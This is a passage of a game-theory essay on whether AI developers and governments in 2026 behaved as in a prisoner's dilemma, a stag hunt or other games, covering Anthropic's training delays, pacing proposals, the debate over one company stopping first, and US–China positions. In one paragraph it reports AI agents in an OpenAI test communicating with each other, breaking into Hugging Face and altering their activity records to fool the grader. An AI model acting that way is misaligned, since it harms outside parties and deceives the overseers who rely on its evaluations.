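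No experiment described here combines a prize for winning with a disaster that harms everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, binding commitments or a coordinated slowdown to their race. If that experiment also included a shared disaster, it would be much closer to the choice between a mutual pause and a race, although the stakes would still be small sums of money.

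## What developers and governments did in 2026

Real decisions about advanced AI involve far larger stakes than any experiment, but nobody announces the payoffs. An observer has to infer how a company or government ranks the outcomes from what it does, and often several rankings would explain the same action.

| What a player does | Games in which it would do so |
|---|---|
| Continues while its rival continues | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, deadlock |
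| Stops although its rival continues | Chicken, harmony |
| Continues although its rival has stopped | Prisoner's dilemma, chicken, deadlock |
| Stops once its rival has stopped | Stag hunt, harmony |

The last two rows would show whether the game is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, but they apply only when a rival has stopped in a way that others can check and expect to last. No leading developer or government stopped in that way in 2026. Public statements add a little evidence, because a player that sincerely asks for a mutual pause is not in deadlock, though it could be in any of the other four games.

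### Stopping after an accident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could exploit weaknesses in software. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* recounts that the AI agents found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers. They then altered the records of their activity to fool the automated grader. OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended some training in the summer and autumn after failures of their own systems.

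A company can have good reason to pause for repairs whatever its rivals do. Suppose a short halt lowers its payoff by 1 through lost progress, while continuing without repairs brings a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would lower it by 20. The expected loss from an accident is 2, so the company halts. If the repairs took long enough to lower its payoff by 5, it would carry on. During the repair, the company ranks its options as in a harmony game. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock over the wider race would also stop for the repair, then resume racing.

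The company also counts only its own losses. The investor David Sacks argues that legal liability already makes developers pay for misaligned AI. Aditya Sinha, in an opinion piece for The New Indian Express, replies that the agents attacked outsiders, that customers' choices would not reflect those outsiders' losses, and that liability applies only after the harm. Lawsuits might be impossible after a large enough catastrophe because nobody would be left to sue.

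In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had made another delay, putting off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no accident had prompted it. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

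Rivals had not stopped. OpenAI and Google both released new models that month, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*. The delay therefore looks like pausing alone, which only a player in chicken or harmony would do. But it may have set Anthropic back very little. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

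Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and described it there as a way to protect its weights. A company that cared only about profit might also delay training to protect its lead. Outsiders also cannot check when training would have started without the delay, although a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

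Anthropic's handling of an earlier model, Mythos, is better evidence that it will give up an advantage while rivals continue. Tech Trenches cites Amodei as saying that the company held the model back from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. But this was a delay in release, and fear of liability could also explain it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a leader that cares only about profit can gain from a brief slowdown if the danger is high enough.

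### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will hold back dangerous models, so that a pause would depend on its lead over competitors. A company in a stag hunt might write such a rule because it fears being overtaken during a pause. A company tempted to race even if everyone else stopped might write it too, since the rule lets it continue whenever stopping would put it at a disadvantage.

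By June Anthropic had also promised to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismisses this as a promise the company will never have to keep, because at least one rival will refuse. That is true if any rival has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. If they all have stag hunt payoffs, such promises could help convince each one that the others will stop.

Amodei went further in September, when he called for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators access much like employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian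 ones. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Altman promised OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis had gone further in a January interview, which Shapira quotes in *Special Report*. When asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every other company and country would pause, he answered, "I think so."

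If Hassabis meant it, Google DeepMind is not in deadlock. But his answer does not show what the company would do once its rivals had stopped, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also call for a mutual pause and then break it.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. His description fits a stag hunt better, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma would gain by racing ahead even with assurance that the other will slow down.

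Martin also mentions pressure from investors, which could produce deadlock. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI shares fell after the calls for a slowdown. If investors value rapid growth enough, a company may do better in a mutual race than in a mutual slowdown, even if its chief executive would prefer the slowdown. But Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, which suggests that investors are not the only influence on the company's decisions.

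The models released in November are weak evidence of which game the companies are playing. Companies may have trained them before September, and in a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, players keep going if their rivals do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Without such a law, Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, as an experiment. It is therefore willing to wait four to six times as long if its competitors have to wait too.

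| Waiting period, if developers kept to it throughout | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic alone | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, which he considers highly uncertain. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days rules out a company that would gladly wait 60 to 90 days alone. It doesn't show whether the game is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because a player in either would support a law that bound everyone.

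Developers would also need a way to measure how fast they were progressing. OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its basic models predict text, according to Zvi in *AI #197*. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. There may be little time to settle the question, since Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus, which Zvi quotes in *AI #193*, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

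### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Developers might call for a slowdown because it would keep them ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The American Conservative expects Amodei's proposed rules to create a cartel, because large companies can afford to comply and new ones can't. It adds that the evaluators are not fully independent, since Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to do the evaluations.

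This explanation doesn't require a catastrophe. Suppose two companies share yearly profits of 100, with 60 going to the leader and 40 to the follower. If a race would cost each of them 15 and give them even chances of ending up with the larger share, each could expect 35 from racing. Both would rather freeze the contest and keep their 60 and 40. A freeze would deny a newcomer with no profits its chance to compete.

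Some of the evidence fits. Sinha writes that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company persuaded Trump to drop a proposed industry regulator because it would entrench the three leading laboratories. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that in September Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, also rejected the calls to slow down. Nvidia sells chips to all the competitors, so a slowdown could hurt its business. But Musk, whose company was not among the leaders, supported Amodei a few weeks after opposing the regulator. Sinha remarks that an endorsement requires no sacrifice if it names no rate of progress.

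Self-interest explains the demand for a law better than it explains Anthropic's own delays, which don't keep newcomers out, though they may have improved the company's reputation. Sinha also doubts that Anthropic controls its regulators, because the Pentagon blacklisted it in March. But a company in trouble with the government might want influence even more.

Amodei could both fear a catastrophe and expect to profit from a slowdown. An agreement's stability depends less on his motive than on who is left out. Leaders who gain from a freeze have a reason to keep it, but the companies and countries behind them would want to refuse.

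### Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the slowdown within days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. Sinha quotes both men, compares their remarks with the model by Roussel and colleagues, and concludes that the two men assume the winner's advantage is as large as possible, which is the case where agreement is hardest.

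Trump's word "hoax" most naturally suggests deadlock, but leaders do not always say in public what they believe. If his government privately accepts that there is some danger, it could be in a prisoner's dilemma. It could even be in a stag hunt but be sure that China will continue, and may talk about victory to show that it can't be intimidated.

China's response is just as ambiguous. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and quotes an article in the state-run *Global Times* that called it an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance. But Amodei had also asked for tighter limits on China's supply of advanced chips, so China was rejecting a slowdown that would leave it behind. It might respond differently if both sides stopped on equal terms.

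Sinha sees the same tension in the essay, which asks the United States both to slow down and to extend its lead. He argues that a laggard stops racing only when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas that Roussel and colleagues use partly support him. Suppose the leader pauses, the laggard races and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. If chip controls widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.3, with the other numbers as before, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 5.7 to 2.7 per cent, because the reckless laggard would be less likely to win. But the laggard would also be slightly harder to persuade to pause, because a catastrophe would have to be 3.9 times as bad as winning is good, up from 3.6.

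The two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Trump and leading technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Amodei writes that the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Neither measure requires anyone to slow down. Even countries in deadlock would want an incident channel, because an accident or a misunderstanding could hurt both. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they set up their hotline in 1963.

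The US government has been willing to restrain individual companies. Parekh says that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. These actions suggest that the government can act quickly against a danger at home, but they aren't evidence of what it would give up in return for Chinese restraint.

In November, Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reported that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. They may have refused because they want to win, or because they see no way to check on each other. Sinha recalls that the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests left out underground explosions, which other countries could not detect from a distance. Under later treaties, countries could use satellites to count missiles, but satellite images cannot show how fast an AI system is improving. A government would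 turn down an agreement it could not verify in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

### Should one company stop first?

A developer that stopped alone could find out whether its rivals would follow. In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised campaigners who want developers to do this without a plan for what happens if the race continues. He called their strategy SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". His definition, quoted in Zvi's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, covers companies that stop, employees who resign and countries that ban AI development, regardless of what others do.

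Alexander supports a mutual pause. In March he wrote *Every Debate On Pausing AI* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. It is an imaginary dialogue in which an opponent keeps attacking a one-sided pause, although the supporter is proposing that China pause too. Pace (2026) quotes a later reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, in which Alexander repeats that his first choice is a pause by everyone. His second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously.

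If both fail, he wants those companies to stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. He fears that if they stop, only careless developers will remain. He puts the overall chance of disaster at 25 per cent, but thinks a very well-run version of this fallback would succeed at least 90 per cent of the time. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the debate, calls it "extremely wild" to expect a lead of 6 to 12 months to produce a solution.

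Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the fallback is the same as openly racing for dominance, because in both cases a company decides that it is one of the good ones and builds dangerous AI as fast as it can. Every rival can use this reasoning, which Tan calls the saviour premium. But Buterin's objection does not show that stopping alone would be safer. If the others continue, the danger remains and the company that stopped has less influence over it.

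Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, says Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that one company stop its capabilities research and move the staff to alignment and products. The company would define the pause to suit itself, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. If others did not follow, it would resume training.

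In the small model used earlier, a company that can end its pause needs much less confidence that its rival will follow. The model assumes a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good. A mutual pause is then worth 0, a mutual race −1.35 and pausing alone −2.20. Suppose the rival will certainly race if the company does, but might pause if the company pauses. A permanent pause is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 39 per cent likely to follow. If the company can resume racing when the rival does not follow, and the delay lowers its payoff by only 0.10, a 7 per cent chance is enough.

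The rival's response would also be unusually good evidence of which game the companies are in. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would use the time to get ahead, while one in a stag hunt would stop if it trusted the pause to last. But a promise to resume if the pause fails could weaken that trust, since the company might resume too early. Irving doubts that companies will keep promises that depend on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, so he thinks a conditional pledge may be no easier to get than a pause. The same doubt applies to a company that pauses alone and has to decide whether the pause has failed.

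Lifland recommends a similar approach for the United States, which would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead.

The US might lose less of its lead than expected if it slowed down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would take away part of the lead. If American companies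 stopped completely, Chinese developers would eventually catch up, because they could continue on their own, though more slowly.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great and developers can make it safe. The first is a reason not to pause alone, but the other two would apply even if everyone paused. He seems to prefer slow development to a race, and either one to nobody building AI at all. His position therefore fits a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma if the choice is between fast and slow development, and deadlock if the alternative is a permanent halt.

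### Is fear of catastrophe rising?

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. The three polls they cite don't establish that trend, because they used different questions rather than repeating one over time. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same year, 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe.

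In an older survey, researchers put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. In the 2023 survey, 38 to 51 per cent of researchers saw a serious danger. Comparing the two figures can't show whether experts have become more worried, because the first is a probability and the second is a share of researchers.

Roussel and colleagues also cite government action, including President Biden's October 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the following month, and the safety institutes that followed. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, more than a year before their paper appeared, which shows that a government's concern can also fall.

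Worry about AI seems to have spread in 2026. Martin attributes a broad shift in public opinion to the Hugging Face attack, evidence of misuse and warnings from researchers. One of those researchers, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic and said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On ModelTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how anger about data centres merged with fear of uncontrolled agents. After the November elections, Zvi described the new Congress as worried about AI. These are impressions of people who follow AI closely, so they are better evidence that the subject has become prominent than that most people have changed their minds.

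Public worry can change a government's payoffs even if its leaders are not afraid. In the small model, a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent gains 0.50 by breaking a mutual pause. If voters would punish it for racing, and this would lower its payoff by 0.6 whatever its rival did, it would instead lose 0.10 by breaking the pause. The prisoner's dilemma would then become a stag hunt. The government would still need to be 78 per cent sure that its rival would pause before pausing became its better choice, and surer than that if voters would also punish it for falling behind.

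Both governments would have to face such a penalty for the pause to hold. If only the American government did, China's would still gain 0.50 by breaking the pause, and the United States would expect this and race too. The three polls provide little evidence about whether China's government would face a penalty, because they surveyed Americans.
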